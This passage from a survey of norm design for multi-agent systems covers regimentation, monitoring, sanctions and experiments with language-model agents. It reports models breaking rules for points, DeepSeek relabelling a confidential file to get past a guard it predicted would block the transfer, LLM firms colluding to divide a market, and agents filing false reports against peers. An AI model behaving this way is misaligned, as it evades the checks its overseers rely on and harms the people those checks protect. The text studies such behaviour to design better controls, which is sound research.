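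In InstAL, a sale by the bankrupt broker would have no institutional effect, so the customer would leave with the goods but not own them. Marino and colleagues' model marks the broker's ability to sell as illegitimate, but a sale still ends the broker's duty to sell. The model does not settle whether the customer becomes the owner. InstAL does settle this, but not always as a court would, since many legal systems protect a buyer who acted in good faith. To add that protection, a designer would need a further rule that a sale without power still transfers ownership if the buyer had no reason to suspect anything.

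The opposite mismatch occurs if a creditor seizes the goods while the broker still has a duty to sell them, because the duty stays in force although nobody can fulfil it. To find such cases, Marino and colleagues pair a model of what the agents can physically do with a record of their powers and duties, and check every combination that can arise. They point out that InstAL links events in the world to events in the institution but leaves the relation between duties and powers implicit. They see similar risks with AI agents that use software tools. These agents may combine permitted actions to gain access that their designers never intended, or receive tasks without the connections needed to carry them out.

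### Power or classification?

Some constitutive rules classify things without giving anyone a power. If the contract provides that a picture taken through a window counts as a photograph of the street, that rule only determines which pictures qualify. *The many faces of counts-as* (Grossi, Meyer and Dignum, 2008) starts from this kind of rule and analyses all counts-as statements as forms of classification.

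The statement "A counts as B in context C" has three readings, from weak to strong. The weakest says that everything that is an A in that context is also a B. This includes trivial cases, such as photographs counting as images, which is true in every context. The middle reading requires the classification to hold in that context but not in general. The strongest also requires the statement to be one of the rules that define the context, not just a consequence of them. Only the strongest reading matches what Searle meant by a constitutive rule.

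*Revisiting Constitutive Rules*, a paper from a 2015 workshop on AI and law, notes that most analytic work on counts-as has concentrated on classification, and returns to its other side, the legal capacity to create, change or destroy an institutional fact by acting. Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, tie that capacity to roles. Certain gestures count as marrying a couple if a person makes them in the role of priest, but not if an actor makes them on a stage. Pressing a switch, by contrast, causes a lamp to light whoever presses it, so Herzig and colleagues also separate counting as from causing.

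The two approaches can usually produce the same verdict on a single case. The broker's loss of power can be rewritten as a classification in which a sale counts as a transfer of ownership only if the broker is solvent. The approaches differ when powers change hands. With an explicit power fluent, one event can end the broker's power under every rule that depends on it, and the solver can list who holds which powers at any moment. With classification alone, that information is spread across the conditions of many rules.

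Power does not help to model a status that nobody creates by acting. In the tender example, an agent that is both buyer and bidder violates the separation of roles for as long as it holds both, whatever it does. InstAL represents such a status with a fluent exempt from inertia, which is true exactly while its conditions are true. This classifies states, whereas G classifies events. InstAL therefore supports both classification and power, and a designer can choose between them for each rule. Classification is enough for deciding whether a picture qualifies as a photograph, but an explicit power is more useful for deciding who may ask for one, particularly if the requestor can pass that power on.

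## Making violations impossible

If only the requestor has the power to ask for photographs, a stranger's request has no effect, and nobody has to detect or punish it. This is regimentation on a small scale. Researchers have also regimented whole systems, some by removing actions from the agents' programs in advance and others by routing the agents' messages through software that blocks forbidden ones.

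### Laws that remove actions in advance

Shoham and Tennenholtz define a social law as a set of pairs (a, φ), where a is an action and φ describes the states in which agents may not take it. A ban on turning left at busy junctions, for example, pairs turning left with the condition of being at a busy junction.

Such bans make the remaining actions more predictable. Without traffic rules, a car turning at a junction may crash, depending on what the other cars do, but suitable rules ensure that it completes the turn. However, each ban removes an action that some agent may need. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore pick out focal states, the situations that agents may start from or want to reach. A law is useful if an agent in any focal state has a lawful plan that is certain to take it to any other, whatever the other agents lawfully do. A ban on all movement would prevent every crash but would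 not be useful, because no agent could travel between focal states.

Their main example is a square grid of n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. Robots move one square at a time and collide if two occupy the same square. If the robots cannot sense each other, a simple law makes them all drive continuously around one circuit that visits every square. They move at the same speed, so they never collide, and each robot eventually passes every destination. But on a 100 by 100 grid, a robot must make 9,999 moves to reach the square just behind it.

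A better law works only if robots can detect others on neighbouring squares. It lays a network of one-way lanes over the grid, gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first, and prescribes a more complicated route inside the blocks between the lanes. Shoham and Tennenholtz proved that this law also prevents all collisions. On a large grid with far fewer robots than rows, a trip that would take n steps on an empty grid takes at most about 3n steps. Each robot can still choose where to go and in what order.

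Shoham and Tennenholtz designed these traffic laws by hand. They also proved that finding a useful law automatically from a description of the agents is NP-complete. A computer can check a proposed law quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. The problem is hard because bans interact. In the proof, an action reliably leads to the next state only if the law bans the opposite action, so a ban that helps at one step may remove the action an agent needs at another.

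Designers need to find a law only once, before the agents start, which makes this result less discouraging. Some cases are also easier. For example, if a robot's state divides into a few components, such as its location and the position of its arm, and only a few laws affect each component, a computer can find a useful law in a reasonable time.

When several useful laws are available, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998), in *Minimal Social Laws*, recommend choosing one that constrains the agents as little as possible. This gives the agents the most room to adapt when their abilities or objectives change.

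### Taking the choice away from the agent

A social law works only if every programmer builds it into their agent. Grossi, Gabbay and van der Torre, in *The Norm Implementation Problem in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, describe regimentation as a change to the system instead. They represent the system as a set of states connected by arrows, where each arrow is an action that leads from one state to another. Some states count as violations by a particular agent, i. If Rₐ is the set of arrows for action a, regimentation replaces it with:

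`R′ₐ = Rₐ − {(w, w′) : preₐ is true in w, and viol(i) is true in w′}`

Here preₐ describes the conditions under which action a can lead to a violation. The formula deletes every arrow for a that starts under those conditions and ends in a violation.

In one example, a robot arm can move a whole stack of blocks at once by picking up a block that has others on top of it. The designer wants it to move only one block at a time, but the arm receives a payoff of 1 for moving the stack and 0 for obeying, so it has a reason to break the rule. Once the designer deletes the arrow for moving a stack, the payoff makes no difference, because the arm can no longer make that move.

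Deleting arrows is a crude solution when nobody knows an action's outcome in advance. If the rules forbid throwing a six, deleting arrows can prevent a violation only by banning all throws. Grossi and colleagues suggest a "retarded precondition", which the system checks after the action instead of before it. The player can throw the die, and the system cancels the throw if it comes up six. Databases similarly reverse an update that conflicts with another. This works only for actions that can be undone, so it would not prevent an agent from leaking a confidential file.

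### Electronic institutions

Electronic institutions regiment what agents say to each other. A designer draws the institution in ISLANDER, a graphical editor, and the AMELI software runs it from the resulting file. Esteva, Rosell and colleagues (2004), in *AMELI*, illustrate this with a market in which buyers and sellers both submit prices.

The designer specifies roles, scenes and permitted messages. The market's roles include buyer, seller and trade manager, and the rules refer to these roles instead of particular agents. A scene is a meeting with a fixed protocol, which the designer draws as a graph. Each point on the graph is a stage of the conversation, and each arrow shows a move to another stage, triggered either by a message or by a time limit if nobody speaks. An arrow can also have a condition, for example that a buyer may accept only the lowest offer. A second graph connects the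 scenes and determines which roles can move between them. Traders start in a meeting room and become buyers or sellers when they enter a trading room.

Once the institution is running, AMELI gives each agent a governor, a program that is the agent's only contact with the institution. A message then takes the following route:

1. The agent sends the message to its governor, which forwards it to the program managing the scene.
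2. The scene manager checks whether the message matches an arrow leading out of the current stage, and whether it meets any conditions on that arrow.
3. If it does, the scene moves to the next stage, and the recipients' governors deliver the message.
4. If it does not, the sender's governor reports the failure, and the message goes no further.

In the published example, a buyer called BIGWire tried to bid 18 euros for zero units. The bid broke one of the conditions, so the scene manager rejected it.

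AMELI can stop an agent from sending a forbidden message, but it cannot make an agent send a required one. When a buyer accepts an offer, its governor records an obligation to pay and removes that obligation once the buyer has paid. The designer could prevent buyers from leaving the scene until they have paid, but a buyer could stay there without paying.

An institution can avoid this problem if it controls whatever the agent owes. In the fish market that d'Inverno and colleagues describe, the auctioneer's announcement that a box is sold triggers a payment from the buyer's account. A library has no such control over a book in somebody's home, and Grossi and colleagues give the duty to return books within two weeks as an example of a norm that designers cannot regiment.

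Organisational models such as MOISE include groups and goals, which electronic institutions leave out. Hübner, Boissier and Bordini (2011), in *A normative programming language for multi-agent organisations*, show how to translate a MOISE description automatically into a simpler language of norms, so that the program running the organisation has to interpret only that language.

### How agents respond to refusals

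Refusing an action does not change what the agent believes or wants. *Where Reliability Lives* tested this in a simulated settlement where agents had duties such as fetching water and hauling ore. A central ledger checked every attempted action against the state of the settlement and refused invalid ones. The researchers then told the agents about a batch of material that did not exist.

Agents that accepted the false report tried to act on it about 900 times in each simulated week. The ledger rejected all 5,455 attempts, so the false report never affected the official record, but the agents wasted a great deal of effort. Agents set to distrust the source made no such attempts.

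These agents were simple programs that could not learn from a refusal. In another test, when somebody else had reserved what they needed, they tried about 41 times per run to use it anyway. Agents running on a language model gave up after one to three attempts, although it is not certain that they stopped because they understood the refusal. None of the tests involved a capable agent looking for a way around the ledger.

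### A guard is only as sound as its record

Abdullah X compared written instructions with barriers in the experiment on confidential files, part of the POLIS research programme. Four models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, Mistral Small 4, GPT-4.1 Mini and DeepSeek V3.2) each went through the same 96 scenarios under six regimes, making 384 runs per regime. The models could avoid needing approval by using a specialist in their own organisation instead of the outside one.

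| Regime | Violations in 384 runs | Tasks completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no guard | 46 | 332 |
| Brief rule in the prompt | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed rule in the prompt | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed rule plus the file's original restriction in the prompt | 7 | 359 |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
| Guard that checks the original restriction and any later approval | 0 | 367 |

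The models broke the rule more often when obeying it earned them fewer points. With no rule or guard, 0% of runs had a violation when using either the internal or the outside specialist earned 10 points. When the payoff for using the internal specialist fell to 2 points, 20.8% of runs had one.

All 22 violations under the label-checking guard occurred in the 96 runs where an ordinary change to the file could alter its label. DeepSeek committed 18 of them and Mistral four. In one run, DeepSeek correctly predicted that the guard would block the transfer, relabelled the file and then sent it. The guard let the file through because the new label permitted the transfer, although nobody had lifted the original restriction. In the same 96 scenarios, the guard that checked the original restriction allowed no violations.

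Abdullah X built this weakness into the guard on purpose, so the experiment shows only how often models used it. The models' instructions said that the guard checked the current label but did not suggest looking for a loophole. In a follow-up using the most tempting cases, the larger model Claude Sonnet 4.5 also broke the rule, doing so in 25% of runs under the same guard.

Two regimes had no violations, but for different reasons. Models given the detailed prompt never attempted a forbidden transfer, while models under the stronger guard did so in 51 runs and were blocked every time. The model could then try something else, and in 44 of those 51 runs it completed the task properly. The prompt relied entirely on the models' cooperation, and 384 runs are too few to rule out a true violation rate of up to about 1%. The guard prevents violations by design, provided that its record is correct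 and models cannot send the file without going through it.

The detailed prompt stated that relabelling a file does not lift its restriction, but the instructions for the label-checking guard did not, so the experiment does not show that prompts are better than guards that check labels. A fair comparison would give the models the same information in both cases.

A guard can apply its rules perfectly and still allow a violation if its record is wrong. The weaker guard relied on the current label, so anyone who could relabel a file could lift its restriction. Under the stronger guard, only approval or an authorised process that removes sensitive content could do so. AMELI similarly protects its records by letting outside agents communicate only with their governors, not with the scene managers. But a protected record can still be wrong. If someone marked a confidential file as unrestricted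 when they created it, even the stronger guard would let it out.

A visible limit can also affect agents that need less than it allows. In a separate POLIS experiment, four agents shared computing capacity, and the system capped each request at 30 units. When the agents knew the cap, some that needed less than 30 units asked for exactly 30. This happened in 7 of 256 decisions by agents serving their own interests, compared with none when the cap was hidden. Among agents told to maximise everyone's welfare, the number rose from 2 to 16. The effect was small, and it disappeared when the researchers told agents to request only what they needed.

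### Physical conditions

Software can refuse a message, but it cannot keep the provider in street A until a photograph arrives. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (Ghoroghi, 2026) discusses this limit using an imaginary office where no occupied room may exceed 28 degrees Celsius. On a hot afternoon, the building receives a request from the electricity grid to use less power, and the program running the building proposes to reduce the cooling. A separate program checks the proposal before it can take effect.

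The checking program predicts a peak of 27.5 degrees, with a margin of error of 1.2 degrees. It refuses the command because the temperature could reach 28.7. A revised plan cools the building in advance and saves less power. Its predicted peak is 26.7 degrees, or 27.9 with the margin, so the program allows it. Ghoroghi chose the margin for illustration and notes that real ones are often larger.

The checking program can guarantee that a refused command never runs, but not that the rooms stay below 28 degrees. The prediction may be wrong by more than the margin, or something the model leaves out may heat the building. Refusing a command can also be unsafe, because the rooms may overheat if nothing changes. Ghoroghi therefore requires a tested default schedule for the building to follow after a refusal.

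It is also easier to detect a command the program wrongly allowed than one it wrongly refused, because thermometers will show that the rooms are too hot, but nobody can measure what a refused command would have done. Ghoroghi would use barriers where the harm is immediate, affects people who had no say in the decision, and is quick to check. Ghoroghi leaves the building's carbon budget to a later audit because a single afternoon makes little difference to it and the emissions are hard to predict.

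### Justified exceptions and vague rules

Making violations impossible also prevents justified ones. Grossi and colleagues mention Admiral Nelson, who defied orders and defeated the Spanish fleet. He became a hero, though he would have faced a court martial if he had failed. If the navy had made disobedience impossible, it would have lost that victory.

Policy makers often favour regimentation because agents make mistakes. But Grossi and colleagues point out that policy makers also make mistakes, since they can't foresee every situation in which their rules will apply. Grossi and colleagues think most people therefore prefer enforcement, at least where the legal system is reliable.

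Designers can write exceptions into a barrier, as the stronger POLIS guard did for approved transfers, but only for situations they foresee. They could also let agents override the barrier and justify themselves afterwards, but the rule would then depend on somebody reviewing each case. The best choice depends on whether wrongly allowing an action or wrongly blocking it would do more harm. A barrier makes sense for file transfers because a leaked file cannot be recalled and a transfer can usually wait for approval. For an assistant that may need to break a rule in an emergency, waiting could do more harm than the violation.

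Designers also cannot regiment a rule unless they can express it in terms a program recognises. AMELI could reject BIGWire's bid because the number of units was part of the message. A hospital's rule against discriminating by age is much harder to program, because agents' messages are not labelled as discriminatory. The designer could block any ranking of patients that uses age, but doctors sometimes have medical reasons to consider it, and a ranking based on years since retirement would still get through. A language model could judge each ranking instead, but it might misjudge some, and agents might learn to word their messages so that it approves them.

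## Detecting and punishing violations

Designers cannot prevent every violation. A library cannot stop a borrower from keeping a book too long, and AMELI cannot make a buyer pay. Designers may also choose to leave a violation possible because agents may have good reasons to break the rule. In both cases, they respond to violations afterwards, which does little good if nobody notices the violation and does harm if the penalty falls on an agent that obeyed.

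### Observation, judgement and sanction

Pierucci and colleagues list three capabilities that such an institution needs. Monitoring detects possible violations in agents' observable behavior, adjudication decides from the evidence whether a violation occurred, and enforcement imposes the penalty. In a library, a scanner records when a book is returned, a program compares that date with the due date and any extension, and another program charges the borrower's account if the book is late. Each step can fail separately. The scanner may miss a book, the program may fail to account for an extension, or the borrower may have closed the account. Monitoring comes first because accountability and sanctions both depend on it (Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, 2018).

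*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) describes a model with two further steps: checking whether agents behave better after a sanction, and changing norms or sanctions that do not work. The paper's programming language, NPL(s), also keeps sanctions separate from norms, so the same violation can have different consequences in different circumstances. In one example, a sanction rule fines an agent called Alice for taking more than three seconds to complete a task, except in an emergency. Missing the deadline in an emergency still violates the norm, but the program can excuse the violation after the event, which a barrier cannot do.

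A further norm in the example obliges an agent, Bob, to collect the fine within two seconds. If Bob fails, another rule requires Bob's removal from the system. Somebody has to carry out that removal too, so the chain of enforcers must end in a step that no agent can refuse, such as a deduction from an account that the institution controls.

Yan and colleagues prefer having agents supervise one another to relying on a central authority, which becomes impractical in large, widely distributed systems. Agents may also observe things that a central program misses, but they can have reasons to lie about them.

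### What a monitor can tell apart

Most early work on norms assumed that monitors see everything. Suppose instead that the requestor in the photograph contract receives each picture at once but learns the provider's location only every hour. The provider was in street A at ten o'clock and in street B at eleven, and the photograph arrived at half past ten. This record fits both a trace in which the provider sent the photograph and then left, which fulfils the obligation, and one in which the provider left first and sent it late, which violates it.

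Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, represent a monitor as a function m. If r is the trace that really occurred, m(r) is the set of all traces that fit the monitor's observations. A norm is simply the set of traces that comply with it. The monitor can then give three verdicts:

- violation, if every trace in m(r) breaks the norm
- compliance, if every trace in m(r) obeys it
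- undecided, if some traces break it and others obey it

An ideal monitor narrows the set of traces down to the true trace r. To prevent false accusations, it is enough that the set always includes r, because if every trace in the set breaks the norm, then r does too. Bulling and colleagues call a monitor sound for a norm if it reports only real violations, and complete if it reports all of them. The hourly location check is sound but incomplete. A faulty sensor could make it unsound by placing the provider in street B when it had never left street A.

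Designers can make monitoring more complete by combining monitors and keeping only the traces that fit what every monitor observed. Bulling and colleagues illustrate this with two cars approaching a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends. The car from the right has priority, and the cars must not be on the stretch together. One monitor checks only whether the car from the right is through by the time the car from the left comes out. It detects a violation if the left-hand car goes first, but if both cars enter and leave together, its record is the same as if they had taken turns properly. Bulling and colleagues also describe three monitors that compare the cars' positions when the left-hand car enters. Together these detect every violation, although none of them does so alone.

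A computer can check whether a set of monitors is complete for a norm written in linear temporal logic. This problem is PSPACE-complete, as is checking whether a system satisfies a formula in that logic. In the worst case, the running time of known methods grows exponentially with the size of the input.

Adding monitors does not help if a violation takes place where the institution has no access. However, Criado notes that the violation's effects may still be visible inside the institution. For example, legal authorities cannot observe a black-market sale, but they can detect and punish the money laundering that follows.

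### Weakening a norm until it is checkable

If better monitoring is too expensive, the designer can change the norm instead. Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2014), in *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors*, imagine a road with a limit of 60 miles per hour, where cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera detects only whether a car is going faster than 70. Fining every driver who might be speeding would punish those who kept to the limit. They prefer to replace the norm with one the camera can check, which forbids only speeds above 70. Everyone who breaks the new norm also breaks the old one, so nobody is fined unfairly, but drivers going 70 are not fined.

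Their general method starts from the yes-or-no questions that a monitor can answer. The answers sort situations into classes, and the monitor cannot tell apart two situations in the same class. For any condition x, the designer can construct two checkable versions. The narrow version, x⁻, covers only the classes in which x is always true. The broad version, x⁺, covers every class in which x is true at least some of the time. If a norm has a triggering condition c, an aim a and a deadline d, the replacements are:

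- for an obligation, condition c⁻, aim a⁺ and deadline d⁻
- for a prohibition, condition c⁻, aim a⁻ and deadline d⁺

Both replacements start only when the original norm has certainly started. The obligation counts as met whenever the agent may have met it, and its deadline arrives only when the original deadline certainly has. The prohibition covers only what is certainly forbidden and ends as soon as the original deadline may have arrived. Neither replacement therefore flags an agent that may have complied. Alechina and colleagues proved that no other checkable norm of this form catches more violations without also catching some innocent agents. The computation can take exponential time, but they showed that the problem is hard, so a much faster general method is unlikely.

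With hourly location checks, the photograph obligation would become something like "send the photograph before a check finds you in another street". A provider who left at 10:20 and sent the photograph at 10:30 would break the contract as written but not the version the requestor can check.

Alechina and colleagues argue that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But announcing the weaker norm also tells drivers that they can drive at 70 without being punished. Designers also have to choose between a few accurate cameras, which enforce the exact limit in a few places, and many cheap ones, which enforce a looser limit along more of the road.

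### When a sanction deters

Detection matters to an agent only through the penalty that follows. Suppose an agent gains g by violating a norm. An agent that violates it is punished with probability p, and an agent that complies is wrongly punished with probability f. The sanction costs s. Leaving out whatever the agent earns either way, a violation is worth g − ps on average and compliance is worth −fs. Compliance pays at least as well if −fs ≥ g − ps, which rearranges to:

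`(p − f)s ≥ g`

The deterrent is therefore the extra risk of punishment from breaking the norm. The table gives the smallest sanction that deters a violation when g = 10 and p = 0.6.

| False-accusation rate f | Smallest sanction that deters | Average loss for an agent that complies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16.7 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.6 | None | Depends on the sanction |

With no false accusations, the sanction must be at least 10/0.6, or about 16.7. If the monitor also punishes a fifth of compliant agents, the sanction must be at least 10/0.4, or 25. When f equals p, the left side of the condition is zero for any sanction, because the agent is equally likely to be punished whether or not it complies. It therefore does better by violating the norm and taking the gain. If f is greater than p, a heavier sanction makes violations more attractive.

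Heavier sanctions can make up for a moderate rate of false accusations, but they also increase the losses of innocent agents. When f is 0.5, an agent that always complies loses 50 on average each time, to prevent violations that would gain another agent 10. In an open system, the compliant agent may leave. The designer may also be unable to raise the sanction far enough, because an agent cannot pay more than it has, and one that can return under a new name may not pay at all.

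These figures are only illustrative. The condition assumes that an agent knows p and f and cares only about its average payoff. Yan and colleagues describe agents that earlier researchers built to weigh the chance of detection in this way, but a language model may misjudge the odds or obey without any threat. The condition also shows a drawback of weakening a norm. The camera cannot catch a driver at 70, so even an enormous fine would not deter an agent that fits the assumptions.

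### Fines in a simulated market

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues designed their market experiment around a version of this condition that ignores false accusations and requires the expected penalty to be at least as large as the extra profit from collusion. Two firms, each run by a language model, sell two products. In every round each firm decides how much of each product to make, up to 100 units in total, and prices fall as total output rises. The firms cannot talk to each other, but they see the results of the last 30 rounds and keep notes. They can collude by dividing the market, so that each has one product almost to itself.

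The market is based on an earlier study by Lin and colleagues. In that study, one firm could make product A for $40 a unit and product B for $50, while the other had the opposite costs. With its demand figures, each firm earns about $1,440 a round if they compete and $1,800 if they divide the market completely, so each gains about $360 a round by colluding.

The institution is a governance graph, a public file that lists the standings a firm can have and the permitted moves between them. A firm starts as active and can be warned, fined and finally suspended. A program called the Oracle, which uses no language model, looks for signs of collusion in the public market data. It checks whether the firms change their output together, whether their outputs stay unusually similar, how much one firm dominates each product and how much each firm specialises. When these measures cross fixed thresholds,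 the Oracle opens a case. Another program, the Controller, checks that the graph allows the proposed move, carries it out and records it in a log that accepts only additions.

Fines take 35%, 75% or 100% of a firm's profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A suspended firm cannot produce for a fixed period, such as five rounds. Two consecutive rounds of improvement earn a firm a credit, which lowers the level of a fine by one step. By Lin and colleagues' figures, a 35% fine would cost a colluding firm $630, enough to remove the gain if collusion led to a fine at least 57% of the time. A 100% fine would remove the gain if imposed only about 20% of the time.

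The researchers compared this institution with a market that had no rules against collusion and with one where the firms' instructions contained a written ban. They ran each version 90 times, using six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They scored each run from 0 to 4 by comparing specialisation and market concentration with the levels that independent competition would produce. A run counted as severe if, for example, a firm's specialisation was more than 2.5 times the competitive level.

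| Regime | Severe collusion | Strong or severe collusion | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% | 71.1% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 68.9% | 3.02 |
| Governance graph | 5.6% | 24.4% | 1.82 |

The graph lowered the mean score in all six pairings. The written ban lowered the score from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms ran on Grok-4 Fast, but raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 when both ran on GPT-5 Mini.

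The threat of fines did not make firms compete from the start. The institution issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions across 81 of the 90 runs. In those runs, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, so many firms seem to have changed their behavior only after the institution responded to them.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers measured collusion by the same two quantities that the Oracle policed. If both firms cut their output of both products equally, prices would rise, but neither specialisation nor concentration would. The Oracle might detect that the firms were acting in parallel, but the score would not show any collusion. Total profits were 16% lower than in the market without rules, which suggests that collusion became less profitable. But some of that fall may consist of fines, so it does not show how much customers would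 have gained. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also warn that firms could learn to exploit fixed thresholds.

### Peer reports and false accusations

The Oracle had access to all the output figures. When no central program has such access, agents can report one another. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) tests peer reporting in three simulations. In one, marketing agents competed for votes from simulated users of a social network. In another, chatbots answered the same requests and competed to be the one users preferred. In the third, fishing businesses shared a lake whose fish stock could collapse. The norms came from real documents, such as Meta's advertising policies and the United Nations code for responsible fishing.

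Half the agents in each simulation were good and half were bad. The researchers trained some of the bad agents on harmful advice and insecure code, neither related to the simulations. They gave others prompts that ranged from an instruction to win at all costs to an explicit instruction to misuse the reporting system. They ran each setting with eight random seeds, for up to 15 rounds per simulation.

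In the simplest version, a single report removed its target from the simulation. The trained bad agents broke more norms than the good ones, as expected. In the social network and chatbot simulations, they also filed false reports against competitors, although nobody had trained or told them to. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In terms of the deterrence condition, f had come close to p, so even permanent removal would have deterred very little.

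The same trained agents reported mostly real violations in the fishing simulation. Ye and Steinhardt say this is because overfishing harms everyone who shares the lake, so even a selfish agent benefits from reporting it. But when they told the bad agents to win at all costs, false reports removed most of the fishing agents within three rounds.

Ye and Steinhardt then compared four ways of handling reports more carefully:

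- Checked: a small language model examines each report, and the target is removed only if the model confirms a violation. A false reporter can try again next round at no cost.
- Backfire: the same check applies, but a reporter whose report fails it is removed. An honest mistake costs as much as a lie.
- RepVote: each agent has a reliability score, and reports from reliable agents count for more.
- EscRepVote: this works like RepVote, but each further false report takes more confirmed reports to make up for than the last.

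In RepVote, an agent with v confirmed reports and w rejected ones has a score of (2 + v)/(3 + v + w), so a new agent starts at 2/3. The check takes place once the scores of the agents reporting a target add up to at least 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check alone. After one false report, its score falls to 1/2 and it needs another agent's support. Two confirmed reports then bring it back to 2/3, so an agent can keep some influence by mixing true reports with false ones.

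EscRepVote closes this loophole by replacing w with k(1 + 2 + … + w), where k sets how severe the penalty is. If k is 3, one false report lowers a new agent's score to 1/3, and the agent needs six confirmed reports to recover. After two false reports, the score is 1/6 and the agent needs 18 confirmed reports to recover.

The researchers rated each mechanism by how much better it was than chance at removing violators while sparing compliant agents. A rating of 1 is no better than removing agents at random. The table gives the ratings for the trained bad agents in each simulation and the lowest rating across all 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent.

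| Mechanism | Social network | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any report removes the target | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings, which makes it the safest choice for a designer who does not know what kind of bad agents to expect. Backfire did best in all three simulations when the bad agents were explicitly told to misuse reports, because it removed them as soon as they lied, but it did badly when good agents made mistakes. In the social network with agents told to win at all costs, Backfire and EscRepVote removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice the share of compliant agents. Ye and Steinhardt also report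 that their best mechanism had half the false-removal rate of the simplest one when both removed the same share of violators.

All these error rates depend on another language model, GPT-5 mini, to identify afterwards the agents that had broken a norm. It agreed with a more expensive judge on 81% to 89% of agents and tended to miss violations. Some apparent false removals may therefore have been correct. The advertising norms also do not mention false reports, so an agent that lied only in its reports could count as compliant. If so, the ratings are somewhat unfair to Backfire, which removes such agents on purpose.

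The ratings show which agents each mechanism removed, but not whether the threat of removal made the others behave better, so the experiment is stronger evidence about detection than about deterrence. Ye and Steinhardt add that a sophisticated agent might try to deceive the small model that checks reports. The bad agents in their experiment were not designed to do this.

EscRepVote may also need changes before anyone uses it for longer than 15 rounds. Its penalties grow with the total number of rejected reports, and honest agents make mistakes too. An agent with 950 of its 1,000 reports confirmed would score about 0.95 under RepVote but only 0.2 under EscRepVote with k set to 3. Letting old rejections expire would help, though dishonest agents could then wait for their records to clear.

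### Why a written rule worked in one experiment but not the other

The written ban in the market experiment had little effect, but a detailed written rule prevented every violation in Abdullah X's experiment on confidential files. Nobody has directly tested why the results differed, so any explanation is an inference from the differences between the two experiments.

Pierucci and colleagues offer a general account of why prompts fail. They borrow a distinction from the political scientists Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom, in which a norm states what somebody must do, while a rule adds an "or else". A prompt is usually only a norm, so an agent may override it when another action brings a larger gain. This account fits the market, but it cannot explain everything, because the requirement about confidential files had no penalty either. If s is zero, the deterrence condition fails whenever a violation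 brings any gain. If the models had only been maximizing points, they would have sent the file without approval wherever that earned more points, and they did not.

The instruction itself evidently influenced those models. If i is the size of that influence, a model complies when i + (p − f)s ≥ g. A written rule can then be enough if the gain is small, as in the short file task, but a larger gain also requires a sanction. By Lin and colleagues' figures, dividing the market raised a firm's profit by about a quarter in every round, and the firms had many rounds to test which quantities were most profitable.

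The two rules also differed in clarity. The detailed rule about files described a specific act that the model could avoid, and the brief version worked less well. The market ban prohibited "specialising on specific products while ceding others to competitors" but did not define how much specialisation was too much. Some specialisation is normal. With the costs Lin and colleagues used, firms that compete independently make about 47 units of the product that is cheaper for them and 27 of the other. The ban also included an instruction to maximise their own profit, and the firms' general instructions were to keep exploring until they found the most profitable allocation. A model could gradually divide the market without taking any step that clearly broke the ban.

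Under the governance graph, each firm received a notice every round with its own and its competitor's current standing and advice to diversify across products. Firms with only the written ban received no such feedback. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from clearer information rather than the fines. Providing information costs much less than running a system of fines and carries no risk of punishing a firm by mistake. Researchers could separate the two effects by sending the same notices without collecting fines, or by adding numerical limits to the written ban. They could also raise the reward for leaking the confidential file and see at what point the detailed rule stops working.

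## Institutions that impose norms on other institutions

Barriers and sanctions make agents follow rules, whether or not the rules are good. If the photograph contract includes a fine, a reliable monitor will fine a provider who refuses to reveal that they are in a clinic. To prevent this, somebody has to regulate the contract itself, which is why the provider wrote a service policy. King and colleagues call the contract and policy together a multi-tier institution, a stack of institutions in which each tier imposes norms on the one below.

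### Why designers need rules too

The people who design institutions are autonomous agents themselves, so their rules can be bad for others in two ways. A designer may impose norms that violate somebody's rights, as the requestor does by demanding locations. Several designers may also write rules that are reasonable individually but badly coordinated. In King's example of workplace safety in the European Union, a country that relaxed its safety rules to reduce labour costs would give its competitors a reason to relax theirs. A European directive, which tells member states what their own laws must achieve, prevented countries from undercutting each other in this way.

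King and colleagues use higher-order norms, which are norms about the norms another institution may or must impose. King rejects letting a higher authority override bad rules because this conflicts with subsidiarity, the principle that whatever can be decided locally should be. A designer can choose how to comply with a higher-order norm, or can break it. For example, the requestor could delete the demand for locations, replace it with a permitted norm that serves the same purpose, or keep it and lose this provider.

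King (2015) also argues in *Governing Government* that designers cannot be regimented because they are autonomous. This is true of parliaments but less obviously true of software. A phone can refuse to load a contract that fails a check, just as AMELI rejects an invalid bid, and the provider's rejection of contracts that break the service policy already works partly in this way. The better argument for breakable norms is that they leave the designer several ways to fix a problem, including some that the higher authority did not think of.

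Norms that can be broken need enforcement at more than one level. King cites von Wright's view that anyone who issues a higher-order norm ultimately wants the agents at the lowest level to act, and uses the lower institution to pass on that wish. Suppose the provider works for a company that wants payment for every photograph. The company could add a third tier, which obliges the provider's policy to require contracts that oblige requestors to pay. The company would then need a way to enforce this norm on whoever writes the policy, and the contract would need a way to enforce payment by the requestor. A contract that obliged the requestor to pay but set no consequence for non-payment would comply with the policy even if the company never got paid, so a careful company would also require a penalty clause.

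### How the tiers fit together

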